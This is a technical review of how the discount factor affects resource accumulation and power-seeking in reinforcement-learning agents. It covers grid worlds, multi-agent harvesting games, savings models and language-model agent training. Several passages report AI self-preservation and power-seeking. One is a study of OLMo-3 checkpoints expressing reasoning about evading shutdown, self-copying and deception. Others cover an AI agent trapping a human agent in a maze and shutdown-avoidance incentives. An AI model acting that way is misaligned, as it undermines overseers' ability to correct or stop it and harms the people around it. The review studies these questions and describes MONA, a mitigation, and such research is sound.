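In *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) describe the usual situation in simulated robotics, where episodes last 1,000 steps but γ is 0.99, for an effective horizon of 100 steps. They report that raising γ to 0.999 to match the episode length rarely works well, and suggest this may be because variance rises or the differences between the values of actions shrink.

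If each reward has independent noise with a variance of 1, the discounted return of an endless episode has a variance of 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. Estimating the return to the same precision therefore takes about ten times as many episodes at γ = 0.999 as at 0.99.

But noise should harm small decisions much more than large investments. The gain from buying the machine at γ = 0.99 is 79 units, about 11 times the standard deviation of the return. At γ = 0.999 the gain is 979 units, about 44 times the standard deviation. An agent that has tried the machine a few times should be able to learn that it is worth buying, so noise alone is a weak explanation for a high-γ agent that fails to buy it.

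The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) studies it in a row of 50 states with an exit at each end. Going left is optimal for every γ, so any other result is a failure of learning. The experiment updates every state and action in turn, which rules out poor exploration as the cause.

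The agent failed at low γ when its approximation grouped neighbouring states together, and coarser groupings needed a higher γ. An agent with a separate value for every state succeeded at every γ. Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the problem is how unevenly action gaps vary between states, rather than how small low discount factors make them, which was the usual explanation. Multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes the gaps 100 times as large, didn't help, and raising all values by 100, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values, did no harm. A method that evened out the gaps solved the task at low γ.

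This explains failures at low γ, but the same row of states also shows what happens at high γ. Suppose actions never fail and the only reward is 1, at the left exit. A step in the wrong direction delays the reward by two steps, so the action gap k steps from the exit is γ^(k−1)(1−γ²).

| γ | Gap 1 step from the exit | Gap 40 steps from the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
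| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |

At γ = 0.9 the gaps are very uneven. At γ = 0.999 they are nearly equal but tiny. The gap 40 steps from the reward is largest at γ of about 0.975, so a decision that far away may be easiest to learn at a moderate γ.

Something similar can happen to a forager deciding when to start on its basket. The basket plan has a return of 2γ²⁰/(1−γ). If the forager picks one more berry first, it gets 1 now and the same plan one step later. Starting immediately is better by 2γ²⁰ − 1, which is 0.64 at γ = 0.99 and 0.96 at γ = 0.999. But the total value of the plan rises from 164 to 1,960 berries, so the loss from a one-step delay falls from 0.4% of the total to 0.05%. If the forager's value estimates are off by 1%, it may not be able to tell that it should start now. The same could happen at every step, and the forager could put off the basket for the whole episode, even though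 never building it would lose nearly half of the total at γ = 0.999.

It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Van Seijen and colleagues found no harm from raising all the values by 100, but their learner was much simpler than a neural network, and they were studying failures at low γ.

A newer remedy for this problem is *reward centering*, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. In an endless task, this lowers the value of every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same, but the forager no longer has to detect a difference of 1 against a total of 1,960. In a task that can terminate, however, subtracting a positive average reward makes staying alive less valuable and so weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown.

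### Payoffs the agent never sees

The forager cannot learn the value of a basket it never builds, whatever γ is. Suppose it has learned to pick berries, and explores by taking a random action on 10% of steps, with moving, picking, chopping and building equally likely. On average, it then chops on one step in 40 and needs 800 steps to collect the twenty pieces of wood for a basket, even if there is always a tree beside it. In a 200-step episode, its chance of collecting twenty is less than one in a million.

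There are ways to reach distant payoffs without experiencing the whole path at once. Tang and colleagues estimate values at a high γ from values at a lower one, by adding a series of correction terms. The error left after K corrections is at most a fraction

$$\left(\frac{\gamma'-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{K+1}$$

of the largest possible return, where γ′ is the higher discount factor. Going from 0.99 to 0.999, this fraction is 0.9^(K+1), so guaranteeing an error below 1% takes 43 corrections. Each correction also adds noise, and in a small example Tang and colleagues found that the best number of corrections was in between.

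Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more optimistic result for agents that learn to reach goals. Under their assumptions, a policy that is optimal for all nearby goals is also optimal for distant ones, provided it acts the same way whether its target is the distant goal or a waypoint on the route to it. If it can cover any distance up to 10, it can cover 20 by passing through a waypoint, then 40, and so on. They also report that some existing methods show this kind of generalization in more complex simulated environments.

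The proof requires the agent to have mastered short trips everywhere in the environment, so it doesn't cover states the agent has never visited, which for the forager would include having a nearly complete basket. But if the agent has visited those states, a policy trained on short trips could behave like a far-sighted one. Agents with short and long training horizons might then gather similar amounts in a sweep.

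### The mismatch between theory and code

Most implementations of policy-gradient methods also don't follow the gradient of the discounted return. The exact gradient multiplies the update for step t by γ^t, so decisions late in the episode count for less. Tang and colleagues note that widely used code leaves this factor out, though it still discounts the rewards that follow each decision. At γ = 0.99, the exact gradient would give a decision at step 500 less than 1% of the weight of one at step 0, while common code gives them equal weight.

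*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) reports that Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, showed that the usual policy gradient update is not the gradient of any objective. The 2022 paper instead treats the update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient. According to *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019), the update accounts for how a change in the policy changes the value of each state, but does not properly account for how the change affects which states the agent visits.

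The predictions for optimal policies still seem to apply to some of these agents. If the policy can choose separately in every state, the missing factor changes only how fast it learns in each state. The update still favours the action with the highest discounted return, so the threshold for buying the machine stays at γ = 20/21. The factor matters when many states share one set of parameters, because a change that improves the policy in one state can worsen it in another, and the weight on each state then affects the outcome. One example is an agent that can't see the clock, since it must act the same way early and late in the episode. For such an agent, the γ in the configuration file doesn't fully specify what training optimises.

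### What each failure would look like in the data

Many of these problems would make the resource count level off or fall at high γ, which could easily be mistaken for the lack of an incentive to accumulate resources.

| Problem | Count of resources | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never finds the payoff | Near zero at every γ | A few lucky runs look completely different from the rest |
| Too little data for the horizon | Rises with γ, then stalls or falls | The peak moves to a higher γ with longer training |
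| Postponed investment | Falls at high γ | Agents buy late, or stop with part of the wood |
| Inflated values for rare states | High even where investment doesn't pay | Agents hold stocks that don't increase their reward |
| Habit rather than goal | Matches the optimal plan in training | Agents keep gathering in worlds where the stock is useless |

Results at low values of γ are also hard to interpret, because both the incentive to invest and the ability to learn a distant payoff can be weak. An increase in accumulation between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 may therefore overstate the effect of patience.

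An agent's return is a more direct sign of failure than the amount it gathers. Suppose an agent trained at γ = 0.999 gathers less than one trained at γ = 0.99. If it earns a lower return, with both returns computed at γ = 0.999, it has failed to learn, because a better policy for its own objective was available. If its return is higher, gathering less may have been the better plan.

A trained agent has to be compared with the optimal policy on discounted return rather than raw score. In one of van Seijen and colleagues' examples, an agent has 12 steps to collect several objects. A low-γ agent takes the small object first and has time to collect everything, while a high-γ agent heads for the large one and runs out of time. The high-γ agent gets a lower score even though its policy is optimal for its own discount factor.

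## Horizon sweeps in grid worlds and simulated economies

Several researchers have varied the discount factor in small simulated worlds, usually while studying something other than resource accumulation, such as the value of a position in a maze or fights over food. Some solved for the optimal policy exactly, which rules out the learning failures described in the previous section but shows only what an ideal agent would do. Others trained agents and recorded their behavior. None of the comparisons between values of γ described below measures a stock that an agent builds up for later use, so they are only indirect evidence about the accumulation conjecture.

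### POWER in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, mapped POWER in a maze with 31 open cells. As in the earlier examples, they used optimal policies and random rewards between 0 and 1, so the maps measure incentives rather than learned behaviour.

At γ = 0.01, the cells with the most POWER are the local junctions. POWER there depends almost entirely on the agent's next step, and the best of n available cells is worth n/(n+1) on average. In a dead end, the agent can stay or go back, which gives it a POWER of about 2/3. In a corridor it has three choices (3/4), and at a three-way junction it has four (4/5). A junction's position in the maze makes almost no difference.

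At γ = 0.99, the cells near the centre of the whole maze have the most POWER. A patient agent will usually settle in one of the best cells, and from the centre it can reach any of them quickly. Harris and simonsdsuo describe POWER as becoming more concentrated as the horizon lengthens, but this concerns the ranking of the cells, and the gaps between them are small. By Turner and colleagues' bound, neighbouring cells differ by at most about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Two cells ten steps apart can therefore differ by about 0.1, which is less than the gap of 0.13 between a junction and a dead end for the short-sighted agent. (A gap of 0.1 per step still adds up to about 10 units of discounted reward at this γ.)

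POWER in the maze also never falls as γ rises, unlike in the earlier example of the hub with two side rooms. The agent can stay in any cell, so it passes through a poor cell only on the way to a better one.

These maps concern accumulation only in the sense of having many reachable options, since the agent in the maze holds nothing.

### Two agents in the same maze

Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze, one standing for a human (H) and one for a powerful AI (A). They first find H's optimal policies, assuming that A moves at random. They then hold those policies fixed and find A's best response to each. Each agent has its own random reward for every combination of the two positions, independent of the other agent's rewards.

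The researchers calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions, then the correlation between the two agents' values. They did this once with the agents allowed to share a cell and once with sharing forbidden. A negative correlation means that situations good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
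| Agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, forbidding overlap reduces the conflict. Each agent loses a possible move when the other stands next to it, so both do better when they keep apart. In one situation where the agents are neighbours, the rule lowers H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. In another, where they are further apart, H's POWER hardly changes (0.653 and 0.651).

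Much of the conflict at γ = 0.1 probably comes from the design of the rewards. H's next reward depends on both agents' moves, so H can only pick the cell that is best on average over A's possible moves. An average over more moves varies less from cell to cell, so H gains less from choosing well. If H has four moves, a rough calculation gives it a POWER of 0.67 when A has three moves and 0.65 when A has four. Harris and simonsdsuo found close to the same values, 0.680 with A in a corridor and 0.653 with A at a junction. In this case A's extra options only make H's rewards harder to control, and A takes nothing from H.

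For far-sighted agents, forbidding overlap makes the conflict worse because A can now trap H in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right. A's POWER is highest when H is in the corridor and A is close enough to block the exit, and H's POWER is low in the same situations. H can't get out for as long as A stays there, and this kind of irreversible loss allows a large difference in POWER to last as γ approaches 1.

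Harris and simonsdsuo also noticed, while trying different discount factors, that the advantage of blocking appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. They didn't publish the data for this, but one would expect a jump if blocking, like the machine that costs 20 units, is worthwhile only above some threshold discount factor.

Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.99 weakens the conflict when the agents can share a cell and leaves it unchanged when they can't, so the correlations don't support the conclusion that far-sighted agents are more at odds than short-sighted ones. The effect of the no-overlap rule does change with γ. The correlation also gives equal weight to every combination of positions, while blocking matters in only a handful of them, so it is a poor measure of how much H loses when A traps it.

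The results also depend on the order in which the agents get their policies. H prepares for an opponent that wanders at random, so it has no chance to learn to stay out of the corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo report that changing the starting assumption about A affected the results fairly strongly in early tests, and they say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation.

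### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents with DQN instead of solving for optimal policies. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the default γ was 0.99. In a game called Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Neither player gains or loses any reward directly from this, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

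The researchers measured aggression by how often the players fired while both were in the game. After 40 million training steps, players were more aggressive when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

Leibo and colleagues then varied γ. Agents with a higher γ were more aggressive, except when apples were very abundant, in which case even they didn't learn to attack. The researchers think this is likely because firing is rewarded only later, when the agent can collect apples without interference. When apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, removing the rival brings no benefit at any γ.

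The explanation can be made more precise with some assumptions. Suppose two players split a steady supply of apples equally. One player spends 5 steps aiming and firing, during which it collects nothing, and then has the whole supply to itself for 25 steps. This is better than sharing if

$$\gamma^5 - \gamma^{30} > 1 - \gamma^5$$

which holds for γ above about 0.87. If aiming takes 15 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.975. Firing is thus an investment, like the machine, except that the benefit expires when the rival returns. A clumsy player also needs more patience than a skilled one to make it worthwhile. Leibo and colleagues found something consistent with this, since agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, which they attribute to the difficulty of hitting a moving target.

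In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture is worth more if both wolves are nearby when it happens. The rate at which a wolf captured the prey alone also rose with γ, which is a less intuitive result.

Patience alone would seem to predict the opposite, that lone hunting falls as γ rises. Suppose a wolf can capture the prey now for a reward of 1, or wait 20 steps for its partner and get 2. Waiting is worth 0.24 at γ = 0.9 and 1.64 at γ = 0.99, so a more patient wolf has more reason to wait. The same is true if the wolves hunt repeatedly. Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of γ only for Gathering. In Wolfpack, the agents with a high γ may have failed to learn the better policy. Hunting together requires more coordination than hunting alone, and larger networks led to fewer lone captures in this game. If a higher γ makes a difficult policy harder to learn, as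 the previous section suggested it can, lone hunting could increase even if it isn't the better plan.

Of the experiments in this section, Gathering comes closest to the part of Turner and colleagues' conjecture about harm to other agents, and the direction of its result agrees with that part. But the result measures how often players fired, not how many apples they collected, and apples give an immediate reward. Leaving apples on the ground also doesn't help more grow, so the game can't show whether a patient agent would conserve a resource.

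### One harvester or twelve

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a similar game, but one in which overharvesting reduces the future supply of apples. An apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby: 0.1 per step with more than four, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and 0 with none. A patch that loses its last apple stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. The agents again learned with DQN at a default γ of 0.99.

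A single agent on a small map learned a sustainable harvesting policy that was close to optimal. The last apple in a patch shows why γ matters here. If the agent leaves it and picks whatever grows back around it, each empty spot is worth pγ/(1−γ), where p is the probability of regrowth per step. With p = 0.01 and five empty spots, the spots are together worth 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and 4.95 at γ = 0.99. Eating the last apple gives an immediate reward of 1, so an agent with γ = 0.99 should leave it, while one with γ = 0.9 does better to eat it than to follow this plan.

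The single-agent result agrees with harvesting theory, but Perolat and colleagues ran that experiment at only one discount factor, so it doesn't show that patience caused the restraint.

With several agents, the outcome was very different even though γ was the same. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents moved fairly aimlessly and apples stayed plentiful. Then they learned to harvest efficiently and emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they acted at random. An agent that leaves an apple in this situation mostly leaves it for the others.

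After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover because the agents learned to use a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps, not because they learned restraint. With fewer agents harvesting at any time, the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

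In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory and kept the others out, which made it the sole owner. It then harvested sustainably, as the sole owner of a fishery should, and earned more than the other agents, which mostly depleted the rest of the map.

This complicates the prediction for a horizon sweep with several agents. If a higher γ makes agents more aggressive, as in Gathering, and aggression protects the apples, raising γ could both increase harm to rivals and leave more apples on the ground. A researcher would need to count both apples and shots to see that conservation and conflict had increased together.

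In an appendix, Perolat and colleagues compared players with γ = 0.99 and players with γ = 0.9 by mixing them in different proportions and plotting the average return of each type. Since apples are the only source of reward, the return measures how much each type takes from the common pool, but not how many apples it leaves behind. The researchers don't discuss the result.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) would make the missing measurement easier. It reimplements the apple-harvesting game and eight others to run on graphics processors, and it measures cooperation in the harvesting game by the number of apples that remain on the map. The paper reports that training is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot, an established alternative. That speed would make it practical to train many agents at each of several discount factors.

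### Harvesting at a fixed discount factor

In a small enough environment, researchers can compare a trained agent with the exact optimum. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) does this for a single agent that harvests a renewable resource with between 6 and 9 possible stock levels. At each step, the agent can harvest nothing, a small amount or a large amount. The large harvest gives more immediate reward but takes more than the resource can regrow in a step, and rewards fall by 90% if the stock reaches zero.

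Barfuss and Mann's agent is an idealised learner that updates its policy as if it had unlimited data each time, which removes the sampling noise of ordinary training. All the harvesting runs used γ = 0.9. They computed two exact benchmarks, the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 and the policy with the highest average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. The table gives each benchmark's average reward relative to the trained agent's.

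| Stock levels | Optimal at γ = 0.9 | Optimal at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.5% | +25% |
| 7 | +1.3% | +1.3% |
| 8 | 0 | +1.9% |
| 9 | +0.3% | +2.4% |

The trained agent did about as well as the optimal policy for its own γ. It earned slightly more average reward than that policy in the environment with 6 levels, which is possible because an agent with γ = 0.9 doesn't maximise average reward.

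The difference between the last two columns shows how much average reward an optimal agent would gain by becoming more patient. With 6 stock levels, going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 1 would raise its average reward by about 27%. With 7 levels, it would gain nothing, although the rules are the same and the capacity is only one unit larger. A horizon sweep in only one of these environments could therefore find a large effect or none, even with perfect learning. The benchmarks measure reward, not the stock left to regrow, so they don't show how much a more patient agent would conserve.

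Barfuss and Mann also changed what the agent could observe. When the agent saw some neighbouring stock levels as identical, it usually earned less. However, a few of these coarser views raised its average reward by about 1% and made it behave as if it were more patient than its γ implied. Two agents with the same γ can therefore conserve different amounts because they see the stock differently.

The researchers did vary γ in a separate navigation task, where an agent on a small grid seeks a reward of 1 and avoids a penalty of −1. An agent that could identify every cell did best with a high γ and little exploration. An agent that could only detect walls to its east or west did better with γ = 0.4 and more exploration than with γ = 0.99 and less exploration. The task involves no resource, but in a resource sweep, raising γ may similarly lower the reward of agents that can't see their own inventory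 or the time remaining, because they can't plan around what they don't observe.

### Learning to save

Saving is closer to accumulation in the strict sense, because capital gives no reward until the agent consumes what the capital produces. *Learning from zero* (Shi, 2022) trained agents on a standard economic model in which output depends on the capital saved in the previous period and on a random shock. The reward is the logarithm of consumption. Output grows with capital to the power 0.4, so capital has diminishing returns.

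This model has an exact solution. The agent should save a share of 0.4γ of its output in every period, whatever its wealth and the size of the shock. Shi trained all the agents at γ = 0.99, for which the optimal share is 39.6%. The same formula tells us what a horizon sweep should find:

| γ | Optimal share of output saved |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 39.6% |
| 0.999 | 39.96% |

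Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 should therefore raise the saving rate by only four percentage points, although the effective horizon becomes a hundred times as long. In the constant-growth model described earlier, the same change reduced the share of the stock consumed from 10% to 0.1%. The difference comes from diminishing returns, which limit how much an additional unit of capital can add to output.

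Shi varied the agents' exploration by changing the amount of random noise in their decisions, and this had a far larger effect than the formula predicts for γ. After a permanent change in the random shocks, the agent that explored least consumed almost everything it had in each period, while the agent that explored most invested nearly everything. An agent with moderate exploration learned a policy very close to the exact solution and received the highest reward.

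For any γ below 1, the optimal policy in this model saves at most 40% of output, so the agent that invested nearly everything had failed to learn it. An experimenter who measured only savings could easily mistake that agent for an extremely patient one. The agent that consumed almost everything had the same γ, which shows that apparent impatience can also come from training.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that where exact dynamic programming is feasible, it generally matches or beats reinforcement learning from samples in the survey's simulations. This supports measuring a trained agent's learning error in a small economy as its distance from the exact solution, before attributing any of its behaviour to its horizon.

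An agent's past experience can also change how much it saves. Kaplowitz (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, simulated households that start with the exact value function and then update it over 50 quarters as they earn, save and lose jobs. Households that had been unemployed more often saved more than others with the same current income and assets. Households that had previously been short of cash spent more of an extra payment (50% against 34%), even when they now had enough not to need it immediately.

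Households in Kaplowitz's model can behave differently even with the same preferences, because their different experiences lead to different errors in their estimates of future value. In long simulations the households appear to return towards the exact solution, so an experiment that measured their savings early could find differences that would later shrink.

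## Discounting and turn limits in language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that search the web, write code or operate a phone. They usually set γ to 1 and limit the horizon by capping the length of the interaction. A few researchers have varied γ, but they measured how long the agents interacted or how much information they gathered, not how many resources they accumulated.

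### What counts as a step

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent built on a language model alternates between writing a response, often a command to a tool, and reading the result. Each exchange is a turn. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a library of training environments, describes three ways to divide this interaction into steps.

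| One action is | Steps in an episode | What γ discounts |
|---|---|---|
| A token | Thousands | Each token of delay |
| A response | The number of turns | Each turn of delay |
| The whole interaction | One | Nothing |

Discounting per token would sharply reduce the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of 0.00004. Even at γ = 0.999, a single response of 4,096 tokens, the limit per turn in *GEM*, would reduce the weight of any reward after it to 0.017, so the model would have a strong reason to think less before acting. According to Liu and colleagues, successful training with tokens as actions tends to use one reward at the end and γ = 1.

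Discounting per turn does not penalize long responses. An agent with γ = 0.9 per turn has an effective horizon of 10 turns, whether each turn takes 20 tokens or 4,000.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. They describe using a lower γ to control length as largely unexplored.

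### Why GRPO leaves γ at 1

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one of the most common algorithms for this training. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here R_i is the total reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes every token in attempt i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

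Discounting per turn requires a separate return for each turn, since a reward at turn 10 is nine steps from turn 1 but only one from turn 9. GRPO uses a single number for the whole attempt. To estimate the value of each turn by comparing attempts, as GRPO does, the model would have to make several new attempts from every turn, and Liu and colleagues point out that the computation required grows exponentially.

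A developer could multiply the final reward by γ once for each turn the attempt took before applying GRPO. This would favour shorter attempts, but the value of γ would hardly matter when every attempt succeeds, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four successful attempts take 4, 6, 8 and 10 turns. Their values of A are 1.35, 0.44, −0.46 and −1.33 at γ = 0.99, and 1.43, 0.35, −0.53 and −1.24 at γ = 0.9.

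Liu and colleagues instead use REINFORCE, an older algorithm. They calculate the discounted return from every turn and normalise the returns over the whole batch, which works with any γ. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) extends group-based methods in this direction by giving each turn its own reward and discounting later rewards turn by turn.

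### How a cap on turns takes γ's place

With γ fixed at 1, the objective doesn't favour a quick solution over a slow one. Liu and colleagues note that developers who use GRPO tune the maximum number of turns, which is the episode length H, to get efficient behaviour.

A turn limit is cruder than a discount. Under a limit of 10 turns, success at turn 9 is worth as much as success at turn 4, whereas with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 it is worth only 59% as much. The limit therefore gives an agent a reason to finish sooner only when it would otherwise run past the limit, and it makes any task that needs more turns impossible.

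GRPO also has no estimate of future value to bootstrap from at the cap, so the cap acts as a termination even if the developer intended it only as a convenience. This limits what the agent can gain by investing. Under a cap of 20 turns, for example, no agent should buy the machine that costs 20 units. Even an agent trained at γ = 1, which does not discount future reward, has no reason to look more than 20 turns ahead.

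Some developers cap tokens instead of turns. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes agent training with limits of 32,000 and 120,000 tokens in different configurations, and the limits include the text that the environment returns. Under such a cap, an agent that opens a long file has fewer tokens left for acting, so its choices change its remaining horizon. Unused tokens are a kind of resource that the agent can conserve but not increase.

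The turn limit also matters when developers test the agent. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the gains from multi-turn training depend on the agent having enough turns, and can shrink or reverse when the limit is tight. For FrozenLake, a small grid-world game, the researchers calculated the exact value of each action given the number of turns left, and found that training did not consistently improve individual actions. An agent that performs well with plenty of turns may therefore not have learned to plan for the number it has left.

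### Does a lower γ help?

The few direct comparisons mostly favour γ = 1. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small model on text-adventure tasks with PPO and found that γ below 1 reduced its success rate. The best configuration used γ = 1 and won 90% of its games.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative comparison. Its agents complete tasks in simulated phone and web applications, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and turning off the others. After each turn, the training code reruns the task's acceptance checks and rewards the agent for any increase in the share that pass. With γ = 0.95 per turn, the two smaller models' attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than under GRPO, but all three model sizes completed fewer tasks than with γ = 1, and the drop was in the hard tasks.

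Some of this loss might be optimal for the discounted objective. At γ = 0.95, an agent that thinks it has finished should spend another turn checking its work only if the check multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/0.95, a relative increase of about 5%. A check is a small investment, and an agent trained with a lower γ should make fewer of them. But abandoning a task that the agent could finish a few turns later is never optimal, because abandoning it earns no further reward. If the agents gave up on long tasks, the cause was probably a weak training signal. At γ = 0.95, the final reward of a 30-turn success has a weight of only 0.23 at the first turn. That may be below the average return in the batch, in which case training discourages the opening moves of a successful attempt.

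*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies a discount factor between whole attempts at the same task instead of between turns. An agent can use an early attempt to learn about the environment and succeed in a later one. With a factor of 0.6, which worked best on a box-pushing puzzle and a shopping task, success in the third attempt gives the first a credit of 0.36. Lowering this factor reduces the value of an attempt that only gathers information.

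### Guessing a number

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on a number-guessing game with different values of the per-turn discount factor γ. The agent has to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower.

Smaller values of γ led to fewer turns, and the number of turns approached the optimum Liu and colleagues give, log₂(50) or about 5.6. The exact average for binary search is lower, at 4.86 guesses, because some guesses hit the number early. In one game, the agent trained at γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21, 23 and then 22, which is close to a perfect binary search. In the example Liu and colleagues print for γ = 0.999, the agent used all ten guesses and repeated at least one.

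They explain this as a lack of incentive to finish early. The incentive is indeed weak at γ = 0.999, where winning at turn 10 is worth only 0.5% less than winning at turn 5, compared with 41% less at γ = 0.9. But if the only reward is for the correct guess, binary search is optimal at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because it gives the best chance of having won by any given turn. This game is therefore another case of the action-gap problem, because γ changes the strength of the training signal but not the optimal policy.

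The experiment provides little evidence about resource accumulation. A longer game at high γ wasted turns, and the agent could accumulate only knowledge of where the number could be.

### What γ discounts in "Learning to Explore"

Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, train agents to decide when to gather information. An agent can try an action, see where it leads, write what it learned into a text memory, and go back. They test the agents on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping, and control of phone and desktop applications.

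The paper states the usual discounted return as its objective, but γ enters the training reward in a different place. At each step, part of the reward is

$$\max\left\{\,q(m),\ \gamma^2\, q(m + \text{new state})\,\right\}$$

where q estimates how well a memory m fits attempts that succeed from the current state. (The full version also includes the agent's plan for exploring.) The first term is the value of acting on what the agent already knows, and the second is the value of the memory after it has looked at one more state. The factor is γ² because exploring takes two steps, one to observe the new state and another to make use of it. The signal for completing the task is added to this without any discount.

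Discounting by γ in this method penalizes gathering information, because the second term is larger only if the new information improves the estimate by a factor of more than 1/γ².

| γ | Improvement needed | Average steps, ALFWorld | Average steps, desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 times | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 17.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 times | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| 0.95 | 1.11 times | 31.8 | 29.4 |
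| 1 | Any | 43.9 | 42.6 |

Agents took more steps as γ rose in all four environments, and about two thirds of the increase on ALFWorld came between γ = 0.9 and γ = 1. Success rates were highest at intermediate values. Hua and colleagues chose γ = 0.9, concluding that agents with γ near 1 explored too much and filled their memory with irrelevant information.

The direction of the result is clear, but the ALFWorld figures need some caution. In their comparison with other methods, Hua and colleagues report 58.5 steps on ALFWorld and 33.2 on the shopping task for their own agent, but their sweep over γ gives 22.5 and 19.8 at their default of 0.9. The comparison and the sweep agree on the phone and desktop tasks.

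This experiment is the closest of these to a horizon sweep, because a more patient agent should gather more information. But the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) doesn't apply, since γ only discounts a delay of two steps. The memory also isn't a resource in the strict sense, because improving it earns the agent reward. An agent that gathers more when the designer reduces the penalty for gathering is therefore doing its task.

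### Instrumental behaviour during the training of OLMo-3

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, measured how often a language model expresses the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions saved at many stages of its training. Each version answered the same 76 text prompts about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception and similar behaviour, and another language model judged the answers.

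The developers first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

| Stage | Instrumental behaviour | 95% interval | Agreement with a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64% |
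| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% | 78% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88% |

More than half of the rise came before any reinforcement learning. The peak at step 200 is also doubtful, since the rate was 34% at step 175 and 38% at step 275, and the two judges agreed least there. The later decline is better supported, because the rate also fell in a larger model of the same family, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end, though Alparslan and colleagues tested that model only at those two stages.

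This training had a very short horizon, measured in turns. In mathematics and code tasks of this kind, an episode is one question and one response, and nothing the model does in one episode carries over to the next. The response also has a token limit, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens for the related Instruct models. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a correct answer to a mathematics problem gives little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, which fits the prediction for short episodes.

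But the study can't test that prediction, because the horizon stayed the same throughout the reinforcement learning while the amount of training increased between step 200 and the final step. The decline could reflect the short tasks, or reinforcement learning on tasks of any length could have made such text less likely. A simpler possible cause is the test's limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which may cut off a model that reasons at length before it states a plan. This would lower the final score if the later copies reasoned for longer.

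### MONA

*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, deliberately shortens the optimisation horizon to stop agents from learning harmful multi-step strategies. Training credits each action only with the reward at that step, as if γ were 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The agent can then still act for later benefit, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

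An agent trained this way would buy the machine if the overseer approved of the purchase, but not for its output, because the output comes later.

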